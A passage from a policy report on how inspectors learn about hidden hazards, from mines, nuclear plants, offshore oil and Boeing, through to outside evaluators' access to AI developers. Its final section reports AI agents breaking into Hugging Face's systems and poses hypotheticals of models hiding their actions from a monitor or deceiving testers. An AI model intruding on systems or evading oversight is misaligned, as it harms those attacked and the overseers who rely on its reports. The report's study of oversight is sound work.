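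OSHA is independent of the immigration service, and its inspectors hadn't caused this fear. Friendlier inspectors would probably have done little to reduce it, because the workers were afraid of what another part of the government might do. Paula Flores, a farm worker near Bakersfield, California, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that if a supervisor threatened workers with immigration enforcement, "Obviously, nobody would report anything." Employers have exploited this fear. ISHN's *Worker reports serious injury, employer gets him arrested by ICE* describes a case in which OSHA concluded that an employer had retaliated against an injured worker by helping to have him arrested.

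Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety*, recommend letting workers complain in a way that reliably hides their identity from their employers. They also suggest that agencies formally guarantee that a complaint won't trigger an investigation of a worker's immigration status. Secure Communities had no effect on complaints or injuries at unionised workplaces. They attribute this to unions helping workers file complaints anonymously.

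### What union mines record

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injuries at union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. She expected non-union miners to report fewer of their injuries, partly because they might fear reprisals. Deaths are almost impossible to hide, and what she calls traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, are hard to hide, but a sore back can much more easily go unreported. The table shows her main estimates, which adjust for differences such as mine size and age.

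| Type of injury | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer (95% confidence interval 29% to 83%) |
| Traumatic injuries, including deaths | 24% fewer (14% to 32%) |
| All injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more |

Union mines look safer when the comparison uses injuries that are harder to hide. An inspector who chose mines by total recorded injuries would tend to visit union mines, even though fewer miners died there.

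The figures also allow a rough estimate of under-reporting. Suppose union mines really had 24% fewer injuries of both kinds. Since they recorded 35% more non-traumatic injuries, non-union mines must have recorded a much smaller share of theirs:

0.765 ÷ 1.351 ≈ 0.57

On that assumption, non-union mines would record about 57 of every 100 non-traumatic injuries that union mines would record. The true gap could be smaller, because some unions may encourage exaggerated claims.

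Unions may make mines safer partly by helping inspectors. Members of the miners' safety committee can accompany an inspector underground and attend the meetings before and after the visit. They can also hold their own inspections and, in extreme cases, shut down a dangerous section. The reduction in traumatic injuries was greatest at large mines, and Morantz suggests that unions at small mines may find it hard to do all this.

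She couldn't show which of these activities mattered, or rule out other differences between the mines as the explanation. Union miners were older on average, for example, and may have been better paid. Only 6% of the mines changed their union status during the period, usually amid wider upheaval, so she couldn't learn much by comparing the same mine before and after it unionised. Still, her results fit what Grittner and Johnson found at unionised workplaces, and Scholz and Gray's finding that inspections requested by workers reduced injuries even without a fine.

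### Millstone's ignored warnings

Workers at Millstone, a nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), the agency received an average of 42 allegations a year about the site. Since 1991, the company's own reviewers had repeatedly found that managers failed to fix the problems employees raised and tended to punish the employees who raised them. The company never properly carried out the reviewers' recommendations.

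The NRC took the number of allegations as evidence that the company's own channels didn't work, though it could also have been a sign that workers trusted the agency. Because so many faults were coming to light at Millstone, the NRC also thought some employees had been keeping quiet. The following year, NRC (1997) listed warning signs for other plants, including a rise in technical allegations to the agency while few employees used the company's own programme for raising concerns.

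In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them before it restarted any of the three reactors. The company also had to hire an outside team, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The team had free access to the site, surveyed staff, and reported to the NRC and the company at the same time. If a worker brought it a safety concern, it had to follow these steps:

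1. It encouraged the worker to tell the company.
2. If the worker refused, it encouraged the worker to tell the NRC.
3. If the worker refused that too, it passed the concern to the NRC itself.

The arrangement was confidential rather than anonymous, because the team had to limit who learned the worker's name but couldn't withhold it from the NRC. Encouraging workers to go to the company first makes sense at most plants, because managers can fix a fault faster than anyone else, but at Millstone the company had a record of punishing people for speaking up. The oversight lasted more than two years. In January 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999) advised the commissioners on whether to end it.

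### A policy without a rule behind it

The NRC had already begun to reconsider how it protected people who raised concerns. In 1993 it set up a review team, which recommended a policy statement, and the agency published one in May 1996. The statement says that companies should maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns with their managers and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. The company should review each concern promptly and tell the employee what it decided.

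In guidance issued in 2005, the NRC said that it expects companies to maintain such an environment but that no regulation requires them to. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, wrote in The Day's *NRC issues new policy on safety culture* that the NRC can't by law force owners to have a good safety culture. He added that when a bad one leads to violations, the NRC's policy can help it get the underlying cause fixed.

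ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* explains that a nuclear worker can report a concern to any NRC employee, including the inspector based at the plant, or call a hotline. GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) describes how allegations of retaliation were handled at the time. An NRC panel discussed whether the case deserved an investigation and how urgent it was. The agency's investigators then settled its priority with the regional administrator and decided whether to investigate fully. The NRC could use the findings to take action against the company, but the power to order the employer to compensate the worker belonged to the Department of Labor.

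A worker who claims retaliation might wait a long time for compensation. In 1997 the NRC considered a "holding period", in which the company would maintain the worker's pay and benefits while the claim was pending. That would have reduced the financial risk of speaking up, even for workers who doubted they would win.

In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved a leaner inspection programme, citing the industry's good safety performance. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the programme cuts resources by about 38% for safety inspections and 50% for security inspections, and that a combined engineering inspection will take place only every three years. With fewer inspections the NRC will depend more on what workers tell it, and workers may have fewer chances to speak to an inspector in person.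 The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* reports that the agency has also overhauled its Differing Views Program, through which its own staff can register disagreement. At Southwest Airlines, the FAA's own inspectors were among the first to raise the alarm.

### Who is in the room

An inspector who wants candid answers should normally interview workers without their managers. She should also keep the company's lawyer out where the law allows it, because the lawyer works for the company and may tell it what the worker said. She need not exclude a union representative or the worker's own lawyer, since either could make the worker feel safer. Heese and Leonelli, Grittner and Johnson, and Morantz didn't compare interviews held with and without a manager present, so their work supports this advice only indirectly, by showing how much fear of the employer matters.

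The inspector should also choose whom she interviews. Suppose ten of a plant's 200 workers know about a sticking valve. If the manager picks the interviewees, he can leave out all ten. If the inspector picks 20 workers at random, she has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them. She can improve her chances by adding people who work near the hazard, such as the night shift's maintenance crew. Even then, a worker who knows about the valve may not mention it.

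Interviewing 20 people also helps to protect whoever speaks. If the inspector talks to one technician on Monday and cites a faulty valve on Tuesday, the manager knows whom to blame. After 20 interviews of similar length, he has to guess. This works less well when only two people could have known about the fault. In that case, the inspector should try to find it independently before raising it, perhaps by testing every valve in the room. The best evidence here that protecting workers' identities helps comes from unionised workplaces, although unions also protect workers in other ways.

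Finally, the inspector should tell workers what she did with their information. Heese and Leonelli's figure of 37% suggests that people become more willing to complain when they see a complaint work, but they studied public announcements rather than replies to individuals. A private reply could still persuade a worker that reporting the next hazard is worthwhile, even if the inspector only explains why she took no action. She can't reply to a caller who left no contact details, but she can post her findings where the whole shift will see them.

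## What anonymous staff surveys reveal

An inspector who interviews 20 of a plant's 200 workers can't tell whether the other 180 are afraid to speak. An anonymous questionnaire lets her ask all 200 without anyone having to be seen talking to her. Norway has surveyed its offshore oil workers this way since 2001.

### Norway's three-way arrangement

Offshore companies in Norway are responsible for safety, and the regulator supervises how they manage it. Unions and employers' associations meet the regulator in the Safety Forum, which comes close to the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Safety representatives on the platforms can halt dangerous work.

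The industry went through major restructuring in the late 1990s, and companies and unions needed to know how it had affected safety. The regulator, which changed its name from the Petroleum Safety Authority to Havtil in 2024, responded with a yearly study of risk known by its Norwegian initials, RNNP. The study combines accident figures, tests of safety equipment and the survey (Havtil, 2026). Companies, unions and the regulator all comment on the results, so they can argue from the same figures.

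The Norwegian Government's *Risk, development and follow-up* acknowledges that the study's quantitative indicators rely mainly on data from the industry. The survey is the main exception, because workers' answers don't pass through their managers.

### Asking everyone offshore

The survey takes place every other year. In 2025 it ran for six weeks, long enough for everyone on a normal offshore rota to have worked at least one trip. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the study's main report, explains the procedure:

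1. A contact person on each platform or rig orders paper forms and hands them out. Workers can also answer online, in Norwegian or English.
2. Workers put paper forms in a return box or post them themselves. Both routes lead to Safetec, a consultancy that runs the survey for the regulator.
3. Workers rate 39 statements about safety from "fully agree" to "fully disagree". They also answer questions about accidents they fear, working conditions, health and injuries.
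4. Each platform or contractor with at least 25 answers gets its own results, compared with the average for similar workplaces.

In 2025 the survey collected 6,349 usable answers. Nobody knows exactly how many people work offshore, so Havtil estimated the response rate from the hours that companies reported:

43,200,811 hours ÷ 1,750 hours per full-time job ≈ 24,686 jobs

6,349 ÷ 24,686 ≈ 25.7%

The response rate fell from 25.9% in 2021 to 23.0% in 2023. Havtil acknowledges that it knows little about who responds. Managers seem more likely to respond than others, and they viewed maintenance more favourably than the people they manage.

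### Pressure and embellished reports

Five of the statements directly concern whether people speak up. The table gives the average answer to each, with the statements shortened. Scores run from 1 (everyone fully agreed) to 5 (everyone fully disagreed), so higher is better.

| Statement | 2007 | 2013 | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am sometimes pressed to work in a way that threatens safety | 4.32 | 4.35 | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.23 |
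| Reports of accidents or dangerous situations are often embellished | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.43 |
| There is pressure not to report injuries that could spoil the statistics | – | 3.89 | 3.67 | 3.98 | 4.05 |
| Caring too much about safety is bad for your career | 4.01 | 4.10 | 3.80 | 3.89 | 3.88 |
| I find it unpleasant to point out breaches of safety rules | 3.64 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.71 |

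Workers have consistently been more willing to say that reports are embellished than that they themselves are pressed to work unsafely, perhaps partly because the first statement is about other people and is easier to agree with.

Of the years shown, 2017 had the lowest results on four of the five scores. The oil price had collapsed in 2014, and the share of respondents who had been through downsizing or layoffs in the past year rose from 19% in 2013 to 69% in 2017. People who fear for their jobs have more to lose by speaking up. The 2025 answers fit this explanation, since workers whose jobs had changed a lot in a reorganisation felt less free to talk about safety than those who had not been through one.

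Since 2023, only the score for pressure not to report injuries has improved by more than chance would explain. The score for embellished reports rose from 3.38 to 3.43, partly because more of the answers came from mobile rigs, where the score is higher. The rigs' share of all answers grew from 29% to 40%. Their score rose from 3.52 to 3.57, while the score on production platforms stayed at 3.35. If the shares had stayed the same, the overall rise would have been less than half as large.

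Averages can also hide a frightened minority. A platform's average is 4 whether everyone answers 4 or three-quarters of the crew answer 5 and a quarter answer 1. In the second case, that quarter fully agree that they are pressed to work unsafely.

Havtil reports that more than 40% of workers said in 2025 that poor maintenance had made their workplace less safe. That was a slight improvement on 2023, yet the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Companies also spent more hours on maintenance, which workers may have noticed more than the growing backlog. An inspector who relied on the survey alone would have missed the backlog.

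Petroleum Safety Authority Norway reported that workers' survey answers had worsened and serious injuries had risen in 2017, even though its indicator of major accident risk had improved. It sent researchers to interview workers. According to Havtil's *RNNP*, more of them had become worried that recent changes in the industry had unintentionally made their work more dangerous.

### Taking the companies' word for it

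In January 2019 Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which examines government agencies for parliament, criticised the regulator for trusting companies too much. It had studied four cases, mostly from 2013 to 2017. At Goliat, the Barents Sea platform where the regulator halted production in 2017, inspectors had found the same serious faults year after year. The operator, Eni, claimed to have corrected serious breaches when it hadn't. The regulator let Goliat start up in January 2016 without checking that Eni had met its conditions, which included controlling anything that could ignite leaking gas.

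Equinor, a part-owner of the platform, had reviewed the work and found that much remained to be done, but the regulator never asked for its report. In September 2017, someone reported a concern about the electrical system. That concern led the regulator to inspect the system and order Eni to stop production, after years of meetings and written assurances had led to no such action.

The regulator had never used the fines available to it, and it halted operations only once in the period. The Office of the Auditor General recommended more checks on whether companies had really fixed their faults, and heavier sanctions where needed. It also found that the regulator generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well. The minister responsible replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and didn't represent the regulator's work overall. The auditors had chosen the cases because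 they needed close attention, so the cases can't show how often companies gave false assurances.

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway accepted much of the criticism. Its director general, Anne Myhrvold, said in the agency's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision* that it had already begun work on most of the points. But the agency's *Honestly speaking* defended the trust-based system and said there was no need to reassess it. The agency then used the auditors' findings as a yardstick for many of its activities that year, according to its *Annual Report 2019*.

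The share of workers who said that accident reports were embellished peaked in 2017, the year the regulator discovered the truth about Goliat. That may be a coincidence, since the survey statement doesn't cover promises of repairs, and a national average can't single out one platform. Results for individual platforms are more useful to an inspector, especially if she compares them with what the company has told her.

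### BP's refineries and the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report on the disaster described a survey that the site's manager had commissioned a few months before the explosion. Consultants from the Telos Group questioned more than 1,000 people and reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real to so many workers.

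After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The panel surveyed the workforce in 2006 and received roughly 7,500 responses. Its 2007 report described an open, trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state and a generally good one at Carson, California. It found that BP had not established trust between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. Managers also tended to be more positive than the operators and maintenance staff who handled the equipment.

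All five refineries had the same owner and the same federal regulator, so local conditions must have contributed a lot to the differences. The comparison can't show that poor answers predict explosions, because the panel surveyed staff after 15 people had died at Texas City, which would make anyone there more critical. Toledo's answers were also among the worst, although it had not had a comparable disaster.

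The Telos survey is better evidence of a warning, because it was done before the accident. But nobody could have used it to predict what would go wrong, since people can say that they expect to die at work without knowing that a particular gauge is wrong. In the accident, operators overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty instrument showed the level inside it falling.

### Deepwater Horizon, five weeks earlier

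The crew of the Deepwater Horizon answered a survey even closer to their disaster. Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, had asked the consultancy Lloyd's Register to review its safety culture through questionnaires and interviews. The review covered hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs. The consultants visited the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010. On 20 April the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.

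The presidential commission on the disaster summarised the results in *Deep Water* (2011). About 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there weren't always enough people to do the work safely. The 46% weren't necessarily afraid themselves, because if everyone on a rig knows of one man who was punished, they may all say that some people fear reprisals.

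The consultants still judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management, but warned that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". The cement at the bottom of the well failed to seal it, but the crew and BP's managers misread a pressure test and thought the well was secure. It then blew out. Nobody could have reported that hazard in a survey, however safe they felt about speaking up, because they didn't recognise it.

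The New York Times reported in July 2010 that some workers had also admitted, in interviews with the consultants, to entering fake observations into Transocean's safety-reporting system. The number of entries was therefore not a reliable measure of the crew's willingness to report.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Boeing's survey covered employees who were a kind of inspector. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside Boeing checks designs and test results against the FAA's rules and approves many of them on the agency's behalf. Boeing selects and pays the unit's engineers and decides whether to promote them. Under an earlier system, such engineers usually dealt directly with an FAA adviser, but now they report to managers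 in the unit, who deal with the agency.

An engineer in this position may have to refuse an approval that her employer wants. If the company interferes with her judgement, the FAA calls it undue pressure. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed these engineers, and roughly 500 responded. About 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

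Four months later the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The survey became public in 2019 through a U.S. House committee investigating the crashes. It showed that part of the FAA's information about Boeing depended on people who were afraid to report interference. It can't show that pressure caused the faulty flight-control software, since it had no questions about any particular design.

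Congress then ordered a review by an expert panel, which published its findings in February 2024. The panel studied seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people. It found that senior managers and other employees described the safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its engineers, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. The risk of retaliation probably matters more to an engineer than whether the FAA's staff are friendly.

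### Do poor scores predict accidents?

These three companies attracted attention because of their disasters. Plenty of workplaces with equally worrying surveys have had no disaster, so nobody writes reports about them. A fairer test has to compare many workplaces, including safe ones.

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. The survey covered nearly the whole American industry. Sites where staff rated the safety culture higher tended to perform better in the same year. The links with performance a year later were less consistent and depended on which questions and measures the researchers compared.

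Even 63 sites are too few for precise estimates. A correlation of 0.3 between survey scores and shutdowns, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 (close to no relationship) to about 0.51 (quite strong). The sites also averaged only 46 answers each, so some of the scores were rough.

Researchers have also pooled studies from other industries. Safety climate is their term for what staff say, usually in a survey, about how their workplace treats safety. *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (Clarke, 2006) combined 32 studies and found that a better climate went with safer behaviour. The link with accidents was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.2, but it was more dependable in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

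*Safety climate and injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. An accident makes people think worse of their employer's attitude to safety, so a poor survey score may partly reflect past accidents. Of the survey topics, workers' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

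Most of this research concerns injuries to individual workers. Major accidents are too rare to study in the same way, and the 2017 results from Norway show that the risk of injury and the risk of a major accident can move in opposite directions. Inspectors have good reason to visit a site with a poor survey score, but only weak reason to skip one that scores well.

### Injuries missing from the log

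Surveys may also predict injuries better than injury records indicate. If frightened workers report fewer injuries, a workplace with a poor climate can have a low recorded rate.

In *Organizational injury rate underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) surveyed 1,390 employees of 38 contractors about safety climate at a large construction site in the north-western United States. Each contractor kept an injury log for OSHA, but the site's owner insured everyone who worked there, so the researchers could also count medical claims. The contractors had logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year but should have logged another 10.90, so 78% of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing.

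The contractors with a poor safety climate failed to record 81% of their injuries, compared with 47% at those with a good one.

| | Poor climate | Good climate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual injuries | 20 | 10 |
| Share left out of the log | 81% | 47% |
| Injuries in the log | about 4 | about 5 |

As in the coal mines that Morantz studied, an inspector who relied on the records alone would go to the safer workplace. The survey, though it covered only one site, would give her reason to distrust the other contractor's low figure.

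A similar but much rougher comparison is possible for Norway. In the 2025 survey, 3.5% of offshore workers said they had been hurt in an accident at work in the past year. Across 24,686 jobs, that rate would mean about 860 people hurt, whereas companies reported 208 injuries to the regulator. Much of the gap must come from small cuts and bruises, which the survey includes but companies needn't report. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether the injured person told a manager or nurse, which is a more direct check on whether workers keep injuries quiet.

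### Who doesn't answer

The people a survey most needs to reach may be the least likely to fill it in. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 20% of them are afraid to raise safety concerns. If a quarter of the frightened staff and half of the rest answer the survey, all honestly, only about 11% of respondents will say they are afraid.

| | Afraid | Not afraid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
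| Response rate | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| Answers | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Share of answers | 11% | 89% | 100% |

Fear appears to affect 11% of staff when it actually affects 20%. If half of the frightened staff who answer also choose the safe option, the apparent figure drops below 6%.

Anyone who knows how much less often frightened staff answer can correct the error. Let s be the share of answers that express fear, and k the response rate of frightened staff divided by that of other staff.

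true share = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

With s = 0.11 and k = 0.5, this gives back the 20%. But nobody knows k, and it can be above 1, because angry people may be keener to answer than contented ones. In Boeing's survey, 29% of respondents were concerned about consequences. If k were 0.5, the share among all the engineers would be 45%. If k were 2, it would be 17%.

A low response rate leaves even more room for error. If only 25.7% of staff answer, as in Norway, and 10% of them express fear, the true share among all staff could in principle be anywhere from 2.6% to 76.9%. The extremes are unrealistic, but collecting more answers at the same response rate wouldn't rule them out. A researcher could learn more by persuading nearly everyone in a small random sample of non-respondents to answer. Changes over time are more reliable than the percentages themselves, as long as the same sorts of people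 keep answering.

### Small teams and coached answers

Some people don't answer because they doubt that the survey is anonymous, and they may be right. Respondents to the Norwegian survey give their sex, age group, nationality, job and platform. Only about 10% of them are women, so a Danish woman in her twenties who works in catering might be the only person on her platform fitting that description.

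The regulator Havtil's *RNNP survey questionnaire have your say on safety and the working environment* promised in 2025 that respondents would be "fully anonymised". Its form for divers, *Trends in Risk Level in Norwegian Petroleum Activity* (2026), makes the weaker promise of strict confidentiality. The form also lets divers withdraw their consent later by contacting named people, which suggests that someone can find an individual's answers.

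The rule against separate results for groups with fewer than 25 answers helps, but it has weaknesses. If a company gets the average for all 30 people on a platform and separately for the 26 on the day shift, it can work out the average for the other four. Results based on 25 answers are also imprecise. If 20% of those respondents express fear, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, even if they were chosen at random. And a team of six would get no separate result, even though it might be the team that maintains the valves.

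Researchers can protect people in small groups with a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one simple version, each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so a "yes" gives nobody away. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who got tails, so about 20% of the staff are afraid. With 450 answers, the coin toss raises the margin of error from about 4 points to about 9, so an inspector can't learn much about a group of six this way.

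Managers can also influence the answers. On Norwegian platforms they help to hand out the survey, which probably raises the response rate but also gives them a chance to tell staff what answers they hope to see. A manager whose bonus depends on the score has a strong reason to do so. Coaching is hard to detect from the answers alone, since a well-coached crew gives much the same answers as a contented one. An inspector can compare the answers with something managers control less, such as insurance claims or the faults she finds on an unannounced visit.

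### Who should ask

A survey is most useful for finding where workers keep quiet about safety problems. If a third of the maintenance crew on one platform say they are under pressure not to report injuries, the inspector knows where to interview people privately and which records to distrust, but she still has to find the hazard herself. The Norwegian form ends with a comment box where a worker could name a faulty valve, but a comment that specific might also reveal who wrote it.

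The firm shouldn't be the only one to see the survey results. Boeing's survey included the right questions, but the public learned of the answers only after two crashes. In Norway an outside contractor collects the forms for the regulator, and unions help oversee the study. The firm shouldn't choose the contractor, just as it shouldn't choose its own auditor. The contractor should keep individual answers to itself and send the group results to the regulator, the firm and the workers' representatives at the same time. A survey of staff at an AI developer would need the same protection, particularly where only a few people work on a sensitive system.

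If the regulator fined firms for bad survey scores, managers would have a strong incentive to coach their staff, and workers might give cheerful answers to protect their employer. The regulator would do better to use the scores to decide where to inspect, and to penalize only the hazards and false reports it finds there.

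## Evaluator access to AI developers by agreement

Mine inspectors can enter a mine without the owner's consent, but outside evaluators of AI systems mostly get access through the developer's agreement. The developer also decides what they see and whom they meet. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required AI companies to accept outside evaluation as of the end of September 2026. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers but does not require it.

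Evaluators don't need permission to test a model the public can already use. METR's website lists 22 risk assessments since March 2023 and marks 19 as partnerships with a developer. The other three cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone could download. Without a developer's consent, METR can't test an unreleased model or check how a company monitors its staff's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

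Developers have often attached strict terms to that consent. According to the answers about OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, evaluators who independently tested a released model could publish what they liked, but what they learned before the release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

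Developers also control the timetable. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days to examine its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut back what it assessed. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who turns down poor terms learns nothing about the model, and the developer can still release it on schedule.

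### METR's pilot with four developers

In early 2026 METR negotiated better terms than these when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out what each side agreed to.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report, which no company had the right to approve. Each company saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in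 response to comments.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that some supporting detail was removed without a note. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it had approved the release of any of its information.

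The option to leave silently can distort what readers learn. Suppose six companies join a pilot like this one and the evaluator finds serious faults at two of them. If those two leave, the public report covers only the four companies without serious faults, and the industry looks safer than it is. METR's report names four participants, and under these terms a reader can't tell whether there was a fifth. The option probably helped METR recruit companies, since a company that could leave only publicly would take a risk by joining that it could avoid by refusing. An evaluator could address both concerns fairly well by publishing the number of companies that started but not the names of those that left.

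METR says that it relies on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions.

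METR describes a series of small decisions that all favoured the companies. Any careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim, but a reader can't judge the combined effect of these decisions. METR takes no payment for this work, so money doesn't explain them, but it receives free use of the companies' models and needs the companies to invite it back. Inspectors who depend on a firm's goodwill rarely say in public how it affects their reports, so METR's account is unusually useful evidence about the drawbacks of access by agreement.

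### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits that study the risk of losing control of AI, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The three investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

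Supporters of cooperation can point out that OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data as the work went on, and that the investigators praised the access they eventually had. A government investigator with a legal order could have demanded every transcript on the first day, but would still have had to notice that some were missing. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI withheld transcripts on purpose. Still, if the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete set.

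OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They told readers that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the worry that, if it made the experience too painful for OpenAI, other developers might not call in outsiders after a serious incident. Air accident investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't refuse an investigation.

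### The September pledges

After the intrusion, both companies promised evaluators much more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also pledged "employee-like access", and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

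On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the four safety measures in the one-page accord is to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess each company's safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't specify how the reviews should work, as Reuters notes, so a company could comply by hiring a lenient evaluator for a week.

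By then, Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership they announced in December 2025 to get more companies using Anthropic's tools. So Faculty's parent company earns money by selling the products of the developer that Faculty is assessing. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, but Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

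Other evaluators tried to set minimum terms before more contracts were signed. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators also argued, in an open letter, that nobody should be embedded at a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture would not meet that condition. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, which would remove the direct payment but still let Anthropic choose whom to invite.

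### Who decides what gets published

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for more control over publication than their leaders' statements had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, only the right to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

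What an evaluator can publish depends on whether the company has a right to comment on the report, redact it or approve it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system missed 30 of 100 simulated attempts by a model to hide what it was doing. If the company may only comment, it can object that the test was unrealistic, but the evaluator can publish anyway. If it may redact, it can remove details of how the monitor works, and perhaps the number 30, but readers can still learn that something is missing. If it must approve the report, it can withhold the whole finding, and outsiders may never learn that it exists. Anthropic's terms would therefore give evaluators that are new to it the least freedom to publish.

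When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Readers therefore have to trust that METR rejected any edits that would have distorted its findings.

The companies have good reasons to want some control over evaluators. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that rivals would pay heavily for, and she might work for one of those rivals next year. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist, so the same people are likely to work with competing developers. Access for outsiders also gives thieves another way to reach an unreleased model. Technology companies normally forbid their contractors to share confidential information, and few people would object to such a rule for server repair.

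The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. An evaluator might find that a model learned to deceive its testers because of one unusual step in its training. Describing the step would let other researchers check her reasoning, but it would also show competitors how the company trains its models. If she leaves it out, the public has to take her word for the cause. A person familiar with earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

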